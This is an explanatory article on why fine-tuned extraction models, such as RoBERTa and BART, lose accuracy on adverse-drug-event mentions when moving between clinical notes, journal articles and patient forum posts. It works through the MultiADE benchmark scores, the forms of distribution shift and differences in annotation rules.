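# Why fine-tuned information-extraction models lose accuracy across text genres

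## What does an extraction model learn, and what changes when the genre changes?

Information extraction turns free text into labelled items that a computer can count, search and compare. Its most common form is entity recognition, in which a program finds each mention of certain kinds of things and labels it with a category. The categories vary by field and include disease names in medicine, monetary figures in finance, and telescopes and wavelengths in astronomy. Other extraction tasks build on these mentions, for example by linking a drug to the rash it caused.

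Drug safety is a major use of information extraction. Clinical trials miss some adverse drug events (ADEs), which are harms that follow the use of a medicine, so researchers also look for them in hospital records, journal articles and patients' online posts. There is too much of this text to read by hand, so they use extraction models, but a model that works on one kind of text often fails on another. In *MultiADE*, a benchmark of six ADE corpora, Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on sentences from journal articles. It scored 69.0 out of 100 on other journal sentences and 6.5 on patients' posts about psychiatric drugs.

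### One side effect in three genres

A genre is a kind of text with its own writers, readers and form. Research papers also call it a "domain" or "text type". *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) lists genre, register, text type, domain and style as terms that research communities use differently or interchangeably. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) draws a workable distinction, using "domain" for differences of topic and "genre" for other differences, such as function and style. By that distinction, a forum post about statins and one about antidepressants share a genre but differ in topic.

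Here are three invented sentences about the same complaint, nausea and vomiting from the diabetes drug metformin. The ADE mention is in bold.

- Clinical note: Pt c/o **N/V** since starting metformin 500 mg BID.
- Journal abstract: A 58-year-old woman developed **severe nausea and vomiting** two weeks after initiation of metformin.
- Forum post: day 3 on metformin and I **can't keep anything down**

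The drug's name is the only content word that all three texts share. The doctor writes for colleagues who know that "c/o" means "complains of" and "BID" means twice a day. The abstract's author writes for strangers who need the whole case in one sentence, and the patient writes for people in the same position. Linguists call this kind of variation register. According to *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), a feature tends to occur in a register because it suits the situation and purpose. The differences are therefore not just noise that a spelling corrector could remove.

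### How a span-based model finds a mention

A fine-tuned extraction model usually starts from an encoder, a neural network of the BERT or RoBERTa family pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. Encoders are small by current standards. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and RoBERTa-large has 355 million, according to *Decoding Text Spans for Efficient and Accurate Named-Entity Recognition* (Maracani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2026). A small classifier sits on top of the encoder. Dai and colleagues used the span-based design described in *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhong and Chen, 2020), and the forum sentence above is short enough to trace through that design.

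The program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It breaks rare words into pieces. *Detecting Entities in the Astrophysics Literature* (Dai and Karimi, 2022) gives the example of "COSMOS", the name of a computing facility, which is not in RoBERTa's vocabulary and reaches the encoder as "C", "OS", "M" and "OS". The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and those around it, so "down" gets different vectors in "can't keep anything down" and "sit down".

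Next the program lists every unbroken run of words as a candidate span. A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 of them, so the ten words of the forum post give 55, such as "day", "day 3" and "day 3 on". Twenty words give 210. Designers cap the length of a span to keep the number down. Maracani and colleagues allow eight words, while *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024) puts the usual limit below five. The cap can matter when the genre changes. Dai and colleagues quote a real ADE mention from a patient forum that is eight words long, "Want to express myself and cry but can't". A model with a five-word cap cannot return it, however it was trained.

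For each span, the program joins the vectors of the first and last tokens with a learned vector for the span's width. A small network turns the result into a probability for each category and for "not a mention", and the program outputs the most probable option. If the model extracts only ADEs, the right output for the forum post is "ADE" for "can't keep anything down" and "not a mention" for the other 54 spans.

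An older design tags every word as the beginning, the inside or the outside of a mention. Dai and Karimi ran both designs on the same encoders and found that the span-based one scored at most 1.5 points higher, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain losses of sixty points.

Fine-tuning is what sets the weights for the task. Annotators first mark the mentions in a corpus by hand, following an annotation guideline, the written rules on what counts as a mention and where it begins and ends. Training then adjusts the weights of the encoder and the classifier together to reduce the loss

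L = −Σ log P(y | s)

where the sum runs over all candidate spans s, and y is the annotators' label for the span, which is "not a mention" for nearly all of them. No definition of a side effect enters the calculation. Any pattern that separates the marked spans from the unmarked ones in that corpus lowers the loss, whether the pattern has to do with side effects or with the way journal authors write. The frequency of mentions goes into the weights too, since every empty span counts in the sum.

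Few-shot prompting skips this training. A user gives a large language model an instruction (list every side effect in the sentence), a few demonstrations, which are sentences with their side effects already written out, and then the new sentence. The model generates its answer as text. Its weights don't change, and the next prompt can use quite different demonstrations. But Maracani and colleagues consider such models too slow and expensive to run for high-volume extraction, because they are large and generate their answers one token at a time.

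*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain shift as a difference between the test text and either the labelled training data, for a fine-tuned model, or the demonstrations, for a prompted one. A handful of demonstrations should make a model depend less on its source domain than thousands of training examples do.

The difference here comes from the fixed weights, not from the model writing out its answer. Fine-tuned models can write out answers too. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned BART, a model that generates text, to produce strings such as "0 3 Drug", which means that a drug name runs from the first token to the fourth.

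### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test text contains 10 true mentions and a model outputs 8. Six match a true mention exactly. One overlaps a true mention but has the wrong boundary, such as "nausea and vomiting" where the annotators marked "severe nausea and vomiting". The last overlaps no true mention.

Precision (P) is the share of the model's outputs that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true mentions that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Strict F1 counts an output as correct only if its boundaries exactly match those of a true mention, while relaxed (or "lenient") F1 accepts any overlap.

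| Matching rule | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Relaxed | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.78 |

Papers often multiply these figures by 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that makes no incorrect extractions but finds only one mention in twenty gets an F1 of about 0.10. Very low scores across genres can therefore come from missed mentions as easily as from incorrect extractions.

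Strict matching also counts a boundary error twice, once as a false output and once as a missed mention. Human annotators make boundary errors too. On forum posts about the painkiller diclofenac in CADEC, one of the six corpora, agreement between annotators was 46.6 under strict matching and 68.7 under relaxed matching. For the successor corpus, CADECv2, Dai and colleagues wrote more detailed rules on boundaries, and strict agreement was 67.4. Comparing F1 between papers is risky because, as the review *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* found, ADE studies differ in their matching rule and some do not state it.

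### Three forms of distribution shift

Machine-learning theory has a compact way to say that two kinds of text differ. Let X be the text and Y its labels. Calderon and colleagues describe a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each text together with each labelling. The source is the genre or corpus that supplies a model's training data, and the target is the one that supplies the test. Distribution shift means that P_S(X, Y) ≠ P_T(X, Y). (How large the resulting loss looks depends on whether one counts down from the model's own source score or from the score of a model trained on the target.)

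A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Kouw and Loog (2018) define three simple shifts in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. In each, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the right label for any given text stays the same. An annotator would mark "can't keep anything down" as a side effect wherever it appeared, but the phrase hardly ever appears in a journal. Dai and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the 3,000 most frequent words of each corpus and, separately, the ADE mentions that occur more than once. Corpora of similar text types shared much of their vocabulary, far more than corpora of different types did.

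**Prior shift** is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while the mentions look the same. The n2c2 corpus of hospital discharge summaries has 1,584 ADE mentions in 66,810 sentences, or about one in every 42 sentences. CADECv2 has 23,538 in 22,389 sentences, or slightly more than one per sentence, which is 44 times as dense. The difference is unsurprising because patients wrote the CADECv2 text in a review form with a box for side effects.

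Bayes' rule shows how a difference in the frequency of ADEs can, by itself, change a classifier's decision. Suppose some wording is 50 times as likely inside an ADE mention as outside one. If one candidate span in 1,000 is an ADE, a span with that wording has about a 5% chance of being one. If 44 in 1,000 are, the chance is about 70%. A classifier that has learned the lower rate will therefore reject the same span that one that has learned the higher rate will accept.

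Genre only partly determines the density of ADEs in a corpus. PHEE, the corpus of journal sentences, has nearly one ADE per sentence, but its makers drew on older corpora of drug effects and, in one of them, selected the sentences already marked with an effect. Whole articles would have far fewer ADEs per sentence. Density also varies among clinical notes. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* reports ADEs in 78.2% of the n2c2 training notes, compared with 12.2% of the training notes from another medical centre, which concern young outpatients on two antidepressants.

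**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), where the same text gets a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but a compliment to mascara. (That paper calls this "label shift", a term other authors use for prior shift.) In extraction, much of the concept shift comes from differences in annotation guidelines. For example, a patient in the PsyTAR corpus of forum posts mentions "hair loss and sexual side effects". PsyTAR's annotators marked two mentions, but PHEE's annotators usually mark such a coordinated phrase as one. A model trained on PHEE tends to return the whole phrase, which strict matching counts as one false positive and two misses, even though the phrase covers both side effects. PHEE's "Effect" category also includes potential benefits of a treatment, which the other corpora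 don't count as ADEs.

Covariate shift, prior shift and concept shift need different remedies. For covariate shift, Kouw and Loog show that the training examples can be reweighted by P_T(X)/P_S(X), which requires only unlabelled text from the target. For prior shift the weight is P_T(Y)/P_S(Y), which requires only the label proportions in the source and target. Concept shift has no such remedy, so someone has to label examples from the target.

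### Why a change of genre brings all three

Each textbook case of dataset shift holds some part of the distribution fixed, which a change of genre seldom does. A text's purpose determines both its wording and its content. A discharge summary records a whole hospital stay and mentions a side effect in passing, whereas a drug review exists largely to describe side effects, in the patient's own words. So the distribution of texts, P(X), and the frequency of labels, P(Y), change together. P(Y) is the average of P(Y | X) over all the texts, so a different mix of texts generally changes P(Y) even if P(Y | X) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) accordingly notes that the usual definitions of covariate shift and prior shift can overlap.

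Concept shift arises mostly because different teams built the corpora under different guidelines, so an experiment across genres nearly always compares guidelines too. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) allows for this by treating a corpus as a sample from a space of varieties whose dimensions include both language and annotation. Dai and colleagues matched the categories of their six corpora by hand, accept that the matching may be imperfect, and call for corpora that cover several domains under a single guideline. Without such corpora, nobody can say with confidence how much of a loss in accuracy is due to the genre and how much to the guidelines.

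The forms of shift are also hard to separate for a more basic reason. Detecting concept shift means checking whether the same text would get different labels in the source and the target, but a forum sentence that never occurs in clinical notes has no label there. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the standard measure of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. Their alternative pairs source examples with nearby target examples and compares the labels within each pair. This measure is well defined, but they tested it on enzyme data and images. For text, the result would depend heavily on how distance is measured, since the encoder determines whether "can't keep anything down" lies near "severe nausea and vomiting".

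Kouw and Loog write that when several shifts occur together, learning will often be impossible unless the two domains are related in a way that a method can exploit, for example if a single predictor does well on both. Such a predictor probably exists for side effects, provided the annotation guidelines are compatible, since a nurse can read all three metformin sentences without trouble. But the fine-tuning loss is computed only on the source corpus, so it does not favour that predictor over one that works only on the source.

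## How much accuracy is lost between clinical notes, articles and online posts?

When the genre changes, fine-tuned models lose a moderate amount of accuracy in extracting drug names and most of their accuracy in extracting adverse drug events (ADEs). In MultiADE, Dai and colleagues trained models on each of six corpora and tested them on all six. ADE models averaged 66 F1 on their own corpus, 57 on another corpus of the same genre and 13 on a corpus of a different genre. For drug names, the averages were 92, 88 and 78.

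These scores come from the paper's first version, from May 2024. Dai and colleagues published a revised version in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* that November, so the final tables may differ. They still concluded that the models generalise too poorly for use on different types of text.

### Six corpora from three genres

Most earlier datasets and competitions for extracting adverse drug events covered a single kind of text, such as tweets or drug labels. Dai and colleagues combined five existing corpora with one they made, CADECv2.

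| Corpus | Genre | Sentences | Drug mentions | ADE mentions | Distinct ADE mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | Clinical notes | 66,810 | 26,800 | 1,584 | 744 |
| MADE | Clinical notes | 61,563 | 15,902 | 1,940 | 501 |
| PHEE | Scholarly articles | 4,844 | 6,028 | 4,630 | 3,284 |
| PsyTAR | Online posts | 3,169 | Not labelled | 4,220 | 2,656 |
| CADEC | Online posts | 7,593 | 1,800 | 6,318 | 3,400 |
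| CADECv2 | Online posts | 22,389 | 4,995 | 23,538 | 8,965 |

The n2c2 corpus consists of 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. In its training notes, 5.3% of drug mentions are linked to a side effect, according to *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*. MADE has 1,089 documents, but they all concern 21 cancer patients at one hospital in Massachusetts. Its annotators also labelled 39,383 other signs, symptoms and diseases, about twenty for every adverse drug event (ADE), so a model has to identify which of a patient's many complaints a drug caused. CADECv2, by contrast, has almost six ADEs for every disease, symptom or other finding.

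PHEE is the only corpus in the benchmark drawn from articles. It contains single sentences from the medical literature, and *PHEE* (2022) describes their source as public medical case reports.

All three corpora of online posts in MultiADE come from AskaPatient, a website where patients review their medicines. PsyTAR has 891 reviews of the antidepressants Zoloft, Lexapro, Cymbalta and Effexor XR (Wegner, Fröhlich and Madan, 2025, *Evaluating knowledge fusion models on detecting adverse drug events in text*). CSIRO (2015), Australia's national science agency, released CADEC, which has 1,250 posts about the painkiller diclofenac and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Dai and colleagues left out tweets because Twitter let researchers share only tweet IDs, so deleted tweets disappear from the corpus. Because the posts are all drug reviews from one site, the results may not hold for tweets or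 chat messages.

The corpora also differ in how varied their ADE mentions are. To compare corpora of different sizes, Dai and colleagues shuffled each corpus's sentences and counted the distinct words and ADE mentions as they went through more of the text. The journal sentences had the greatest variety of both. Clinical notes can also have a rich general vocabulary, but they describe ADEs in a much narrower range of terms.

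### How CADECv2 was made

CADEC covers only two groups of drugs. For CADECv2, Dai and colleagues collected 3,548 posts that patients wrote between 2001 and 2019 about 26 drugs, including drugs for depression, high blood pressure and stomach problems. The corpus keeps only the free text and omits the review form's fixed fields for age, sex and dosage.

Three annotators with a clinical or public health background labelled more than 1,000 posts each, and four computer scientists labelled fewer than 500 each. They first practised twice on 100 posts that are not in the corpus, discussed their disagreements and revised the guideline. Two or more people independently labelled 996 of the final posts to check how well they agreed.

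The guideline has five categories: drugs, ADEs, the disease a patient takes the drug for, the symptoms of that disease, and "findings", which cover unclear cases and side effects that the patient did not personally experience. Under the added rules on boundaries, annotators should drop a modifier if the medical meaning stays the same without it, so "Completely ruined my sex life" becomes "ruined sex life". But they should keep all of "coughing all day", which is more specific than "coughing", and words for severity, such as "acute".

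A mention can also have a gap in it. In "have much muscle pain and fatigue", the annotators marked "muscle pain" and "muscle fatigue". A span-based model cannot return "muscle fatigue" here, whatever corpus it was trained on, because the two words are not next to each other.

### Matching the labels and training the models

The six corpora have between 4 and 21 categories each, and Dai and colleagues matched them by meaning instead of by name. This mattered most for PHEE, whose annotators used "Adverse_event" mainly for words that signal an event, such as "developed". They labelled the reaction itself as "Effect", so the benchmark counts "Effect" as an ADE. PsyTAR's 519 withdrawal symptoms stayed in a category of their own, so a model that returns one of them as an ADE makes an error.

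Dai and colleagues trained separate models for drugs and ADEs, the categories that the most corpora share. For each model, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training set of one corpus. They used the same corpus's development set, a portion held back from training, to choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which saved version of the model to keep. They then tested the model on the test sets of all the corpora.

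No text from the target corpus is used before the final test. A hospital is in the same position if it downloads a published model and has no labelled notes of its own.

Dai and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds and reported the mean strict F1. They did not test large language models in the first version, citing privacy, cost and earlier evidence that these models still performed worse than fine-tuned ones.

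### Drug names

Rows show the training corpus and columns the test corpus. Scores on a model's own corpus are in bold. PsyTAR is missing because it has no drug labels.

| Trained on | n2c2 | MADE | PHEE | CADEC | CADECv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | **92.2** | 84.5 | 83.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| MADE | 85.6 | **91.8** | 79.9 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| PHEE | 75.7 | 69.6 | **89.2** | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| CADEC | 71.9 | 65.8 | 70.9 | **96.2** | 89.0 |
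| CADECv2 | 73.2 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | **91.7** |

Every model scores about 90 or more on its own corpus, and between 65.8 and 88.4 in a new genre. Dai and colleagues describe the n2c2 model's fall from 92.2 to 83.1 on journal sentences as dramatic. That word seems too strong for a model that still finds most of the drugs in a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

Changing genre hardly affects models trained on clinical notes. The n2c2 model does better on CADEC's forum posts (88.0) than on the clinical notes in MADE (84.5). CADEC may be an easy test, since its posts review only 12 drugs and contain 323 distinct drug mentions, compared with 2,907 in n2c2. The same lack of variety may explain why CADEC is a poor corpus to train on. The CADEC model scores 96.2 on its own test set, the highest score of all, but 65.8 on MADE, the lowest score in a new genre.

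### Adverse drug events

| Trained on | n2c2 | MADE | PHEE | PsyTAR | CADEC | CADECv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | **51.8** | 50.3 | 34.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| MADE | 38.5 | **68.7** | 23.9 | 1.5 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| PHEE | 7.7 | 10.5 | **69.0** | 6.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| PsyTAR | 4.3 | 5.5 | 27.6 | **68.5** | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| CADEC | 5.9 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 54.2 | **67.7** | 68.9 |
| CADECv2 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 38.7 | 57.8 | 69.4 | **72.0** |

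A model trained on PsyTAR scores 68.5 there, so the PHEE model's 6.5 does not mean that PsyTAR is unusually hard. Wegner and colleagues got similar results when they trained and tested BERT on one corpus at a time, also with strict matching. It scored 70.0 on PsyTAR, 71.8 on CADEC and 75.4 on a set of medical case reports that supplied part of PHEE. So encoder models can learn to extract ADEs from articles and from patients' posts about equally well, but they need training examples from each genre.

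The n2c2 model does worse still, with an F1 of 51.8 on its own corpus and 0.2 on PsyTAR. If everything it returned were correct, an F1 of 0.2 would mean that it found about four of PsyTAR's 4,220 ADEs. All three runs scored near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model's score on PsyTAR is 51.6 points below its score on n2c2, and 68.3 points below that of a model trained on PsyTAR. The second gap is larger because the n2c2 model is weak even on its own corpus.

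When the genre changes, all 17 scores on clinical notes or posts are below 14. The five scores on PHEE are higher, between 22.5 and 38.7, though they vary more from run to run. A model trained on CADECv2 scores 38.7 on PHEE, but a model trained on PHEE scores only 10.3 on CADECv2. A single measure of how different two corpora are therefore cannot predict the loss, because it would have the same value in both directions.

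Dai and colleagues write that the n2c2 model scores below 10 on PHEE and on all three corpora of posts, but their table lists its PHEE score as 34.5. The table is probably right, because the model's six test scores, including the 34.5, average to the 24.3 that the table also lists. If the PHEE score were below 10, the average could not be much above 20.

Those averages also favour models trained on online posts, because half of the test sets are posts. The CADECv2 model has the highest average, 42.9, and the PHEE model has the lowest, 19.5. If each genre counts equally, their averages are 38 and 29, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 9.

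### Why the two sets of scores differ so much

Averages by genre make the contrast between drug names and ADEs easier to see. They leave out each model's score on its own corpus.

| Trained on | Tested on | Drug names | ADEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Other clinical notes | 85 | 44 |
| Clinical notes | Articles | 82 | 29 |
| Clinical notes | Online posts | 87 | 6 |
| Articles | Clinical notes | 73 | 9 |
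| Articles | Online posts | 82 | 10 |
| Online posts | Clinical notes | 69 | 8 |
| Online posts | Articles | 73 | 30 |
| Online posts | Other online posts | 91 | 61 |

The results for drug names rule out two simple explanations of the collapse on ADEs. The PHEE models for drugs and ADEs start from the same encoder and are tested on the same CADEC posts, but they score 83.8 and 13.1, so the collapse is not due to a general inability of RoBERTa to handle the language of a new genre. A shortage of training examples does not explain it either. PHEE has 6,028 drug mentions and 4,630 ADE mentions, which is not a large difference. CADECv2 has almost five times as many ADEs as drugs, yet its drug model scores 73.2 on n2c2 and its ADE model 5.6.

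The remaining explanations are the kind of information the model has to find and the way annotators marked it. Drug names stay the same across genres, but the wording of side effects changes, as in the metformin examples. Identifying a drug name also seldom depends on the surrounding text, whereas nausea is an ADE only if a drug caused it.

MultiADE also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses when the corpus changes but the genre doesn't. The two ADE models trained on clinical notes average 60 on their own corpus, 44 on the other corpus of notes and 12 in other genres. For the three models trained on posts, the corresponding averages are 69, 61 and 15. Both groups lose far more accuracy when the genre changes than when only the corpus does.

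The comparison somewhat favors the posts, because CADEC and CADECv2 come from the same website, follow largely the same guideline, include posts about diclofenac and have 53 posts with duplicated content. These similarities may be why the CADEC model scores slightly higher on CADECv2 (68.9) than on its own test set (67.7). Articles can't be compared this way because PHEE is the only article corpus here, so some of the PHEE model's loss could come from peculiarities of PHEE that other collections of journal text don't share.

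More tests within a single genre would help here. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) lists one as future work, inspired by *MultiADE*. The plan is to train models on a new set of discharge summaries of elderly patients and test them on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the hospital database that n2c2's notes come from, and then to do the reverse. Both datasets consist of clinical notes, so the test would measure the effect of a new hospital and patient group rather than a new genre.

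### The BART results

Dai and colleagues repeated the tests with BART, which writes out the position and category of each mention. Many of its average scores are very low. The BART drug model trained on n2c2 averages 30.8 on its own corpus, compared with 92.2 for the span-based model, but the standard deviation over the three BART runs is 43.5, larger than the mean.

Five of the eleven BART models seem to have had one or two of their three runs score 0. If one run scores x and the other two score 0, the mean is x/3 and the standard deviation is √2·x/3, which is 1.41 times the mean. If two runs score x and one scores 0, the standard deviation is 0.71 times the mean. Each of the five models matches one of these ratios almost exactly.

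| BART model | Reported F1 on its own corpus | Three runs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| n2c2, drugs | 30.8 ± 43.5 | 92.4, 0, 0 |
| MADE, drugs | 60.9 ± 43.1 | 91.4, 91.4, 0 |
| CADECv2, drugs | 60.3 ± 42.7 | 90.5, 90.5, 0 |
| n2c2, ADEs | 15.3 ± 21.6 | 45.9, 0, 0 |
| MADE, ADEs | 41.1 ± 29.1 | 61.7, 61.7, 0 |

The individual runs in the last column are inferred, because the tables contain only means and standard deviations. If the inference is right, seven of the 33 training runs failed outright and the rest worked normally. Dai and colleagues note that BART does worse on long inputs, especially in n2c2 and MADE, and those two corpora account for four of the five models.

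Averaging working and failed runs hides how well the working ones transferred. The n2c2 drug model averaged 27.6 on PHEE, but if two of its three runs scored zero, the third scored 82.8, almost the same as the span-based model's 83.1. By the same reasoning, the one working n2c2 model for ADEs scored about 40 on PHEE, which is another reason to believe the 34.5 in the span-based table over the "below 10" in the text.

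The other four ADE models trained reliably and show the same sharp drop in accuracy as the span-based ones. BART trained on PHEE scores 71.3 on PHEE, 11.0 on PsyTAR and 4.4 on n2c2. The near-zero scores are therefore not specific to RoBERTa or to span classification. BART does better than the span-based models in one direction, from posts to articles. Its PsyTAR model scores 42.0 on PHEE, compared with 27.6 for the span-based model, and its CADEC model scores 37.4, compared with 22.5.

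The three runs of the BART drug model trained on PHEE score similarly on PHEE's journal sentences, with a mean of 88.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. On CADEC's forum posts, the mean is 62.6 and the standard deviation is 15.9, which for three runs implies a gap of more than 30 points between the best and the worst. The PHEE scores are so close together that someone who used them to choose a run could easily have ended up with the worst one for forum posts.

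## How much of the measured drop is a real failure to transfer?

A model trained on journal sentences scores 69.0 on other journal sentences and 6.5 on patients' posts, but some of that 62.5-point drop may not be a failure to transfer. The posts might be harder for any model, and their annotators might have followed different rules. Strict matching also gives no credit when the model finds a side effect but cuts it off a word too early. All three problems occur in ADE extraction. Together they can account for the whole drop between two corpora of the same genre, but they probably account for less than half of the drop between genres.

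### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues describe each transfer with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target. ST is the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target, which is the cross-genre score when the two differ in genre. From these they define:

source drop = SS − ST

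target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

The source drop compares the model with its own performance at home. The target drop compares it with a rival that had labelled examples of the target to learn from. Adding and subtracting TT shows how the two are related:

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

The in-domain difference does not include ST. It is positive if the target is harder than the source for a properly trained model and negative if the target is easier, so it carries no information about transfer. Yet it is part of the source drop, the figure most papers report.

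Suppose a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, a source drop of 15 points in both cases. If a model trained on the first new domain scores 80 there, only 5 of the 15 points are a failure to transfer. If a model trained on the second scores 70 there, the original model beats it by 5 points, so it is hard to attribute any of the drop to a failure to transfer.

The signs of the two drops give four scenarios.

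| Scenario | Source drop | Target drop | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Positive | Positive | ST is below both SS and TT |
| Observed | Positive | Negative | TT < ST < SS |
| Unobserved | Negative | Positive | SS < ST < TT |
| No challenge | Negative | Negative | ST is above both SS and TT |

"Observed" and "unobserved" refer to what a user of the model would notice. In the unobserved scenario, the model does better on the new text than on the kind of text it was trained on, so nothing seems wrong, even though a model trained on the new text would do better still.

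A negative target drop is surprising because training on the target should be the best preparation for it. Calderon and colleagues explain it with an analogy to mathematics problems. A model trained only on graduate problems may fail to learn even the elementary steps, while one trained on school problems can solve the warm-up questions in the graduate set. Another possible cause is that the source may have more training data. Their benchmark rules this out by giving every domain in a task the same number of training examples, which MultiADE does not do.

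### The ADE scores by both measures

| Source → target | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEE → PsyTAR | 69.0 | 6.5 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 0.5 | Classic |
| n2c2 → MADE | 51.8 | 50.3 | 68.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | −16.9 | Classic |
| MADE → n2c2 | 68.7 | 38.5 | 51.8 | 30.2 | 13.3 | 16.9 | Classic |
| CADECv2 → CADEC | 72.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 2.6 | −1.7 | 4.3 | Observed |
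| CADEC → CADECv2 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 72.0 | −1.2 | 3.1 | −4.3 | Unobserved |

For PHEE and PsyTAR the choice of measure makes no difference. For the two corpora of clinical notes it changes the story. Going from n2c2 to MADE, the model loses 1.5 points and looks almost perfectly robust, but it is 18.4 points worse than a model trained on MADE. Going the other way, the source drop is 30.2, and more than half of that is there because n2c2 is a hard corpus for everyone. Someone who looked only at source drops would conclude that n2c2 is by far the better corpus to train on. By target drop the two directions are fairly close, and MADE comes out slightly ahead. (The n2c2 model's score on MADE also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7.)

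The CADECv2 model scores higher than the CADEC model on CADEC's own test set, probably mainly because CADECv2 has almost four times as many labelled ADEs. The two corpora also share some duplicated posts. TT therefore depends on the target's own training data and is not a fixed ceiling.

The other 25 ADE transfers in MultiADE are all classic. Leaving out n2c2, the models score between 67.7 and 72.0 on their own corpora, so a harder target could explain at most 4.3 points of the drop between any two of those five corpora. For the 22 transfers between genres, the average drop is 53.4 points, whether measured as source drop or target drop. The two averages must agree because each pair of corpora counts once in each direction. The smallest source drop among these transfers is 17.3 points, from n2c2 to PHEE, but the target drop for that transfer is 34.5, and no transfer between genres has a target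 drop below 30.

### When a large source drop means a harder target

Calderon and colleagues found a different pattern in other language tasks, where a large source drop often reflects a harder target. They measured both drops on seven tasks, across more than 14,000 domain shifts. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference explained between 75% and 96% of the variance in the source drop in five of the seven tasks. They conclude that robustness research has made the problem look worse than it is, because it tends to test models on deliberately difficult texts and report only the source drop.

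This result is partly arithmetic. The source drop is the sum of the target drop and the in-domain difference, so if the target drop hardly varies, the in-domain difference must account for nearly all the variation in the source drop. In those five tasks, which include question answering and summarisation, large fine-tuned models lost about 1.5 points or less on average, so there was little failure to transfer.

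The task closest to information extraction is aspect-based sentiment analysis, which means finding the features of a product or service that a review comments on. RoBERTa-large lost an average of 23.9 points on this task, and for fine-tuned models the in-domain difference explained only 27% of the variance in the source drop. The 22 ADE transfers between genres show a similar pattern. The in-domain difference explains about 32% of the variance in their source drops, but only because n2c2 is so much harder than the other corpora. The finding about harder targets is a good reason to report both drops, but it does not account for the large losses on ADEs.

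If only one drop is available, Calderon and colleagues recommend the target drop, because in most of their tasks the cross-domain score follows TT more closely than SS. If the source and target are independent draws from the same pool of domains, then

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2[Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

so whenever ST moves more with TT than with SS, the target drop varies less from one shift to the next. The trouble is that computing it takes enough labelled target text to train a model, and people who have that text seldom need to transfer a model from elsewhere.

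A target can become harder just because its labels occur at a different rate. In the question-answering task, Calderon and colleagues first set the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every domain, then let it vary between 5% and 40%, as it did in the original data. The average drop for RoBERTa-large rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because shifts to easier domains cancelled out shifts to harder ones. But its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. ADE rates vary far more than that, so a result from a single pair of ADE corpora is somewhat suspect.

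### Different annotation rules

The target drop controls for how hard the target is, but not for differences in annotation rules between the source and the target, because only the model trained on the target has learned the target's rules.

Lists are the clearest case, since PHEE's annotators usually mark a whole list as one mention and PsyTAR's mark each item. The cost is easy to work out from another way of writing F1, with TP for correct outputs, FP for false outputs and FN for missed mentions:

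F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a post lists five side effects in a row. If a PHEE model returns the whole list as one output, strict matching counts one false output and five misses. If a PsyTAR model splits a five-item list in a journal sentence into separate outputs, strict matching counts five false outputs and one miss. Both cases produce six errors, although a doctor reading either output would learn about all five side effects. Relaxed matching may not help much, since some scoring programs let one output match only one mention.

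Severity words cause a similar problem. PHEE labels them separately, but Dai and colleagues found that its annotators sometimes included them in the side effect, as in "severe rhabdomyolysis water intoxication". MADE also labels severity separately, with 3,908 mentions, while CADECv2's guideline includes the severity word in the ADE. A model trained on MADE could therefore return "stomach pain" where CADECv2 requires "acute stomach pain", and strict matching would count that as completely wrong.

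PHEE also counts the benefits of a treatment as effects, and even models trained on PHEE did worse on benefits than on harms. The guideline for labeling patients' posts doesn't count a benefit as an ADE, so a model trained on those posts hasn't been trained to return benefits. Each benefit it omits lowers its recall on PHEE, even though a drug-safety team would want benefits left out.

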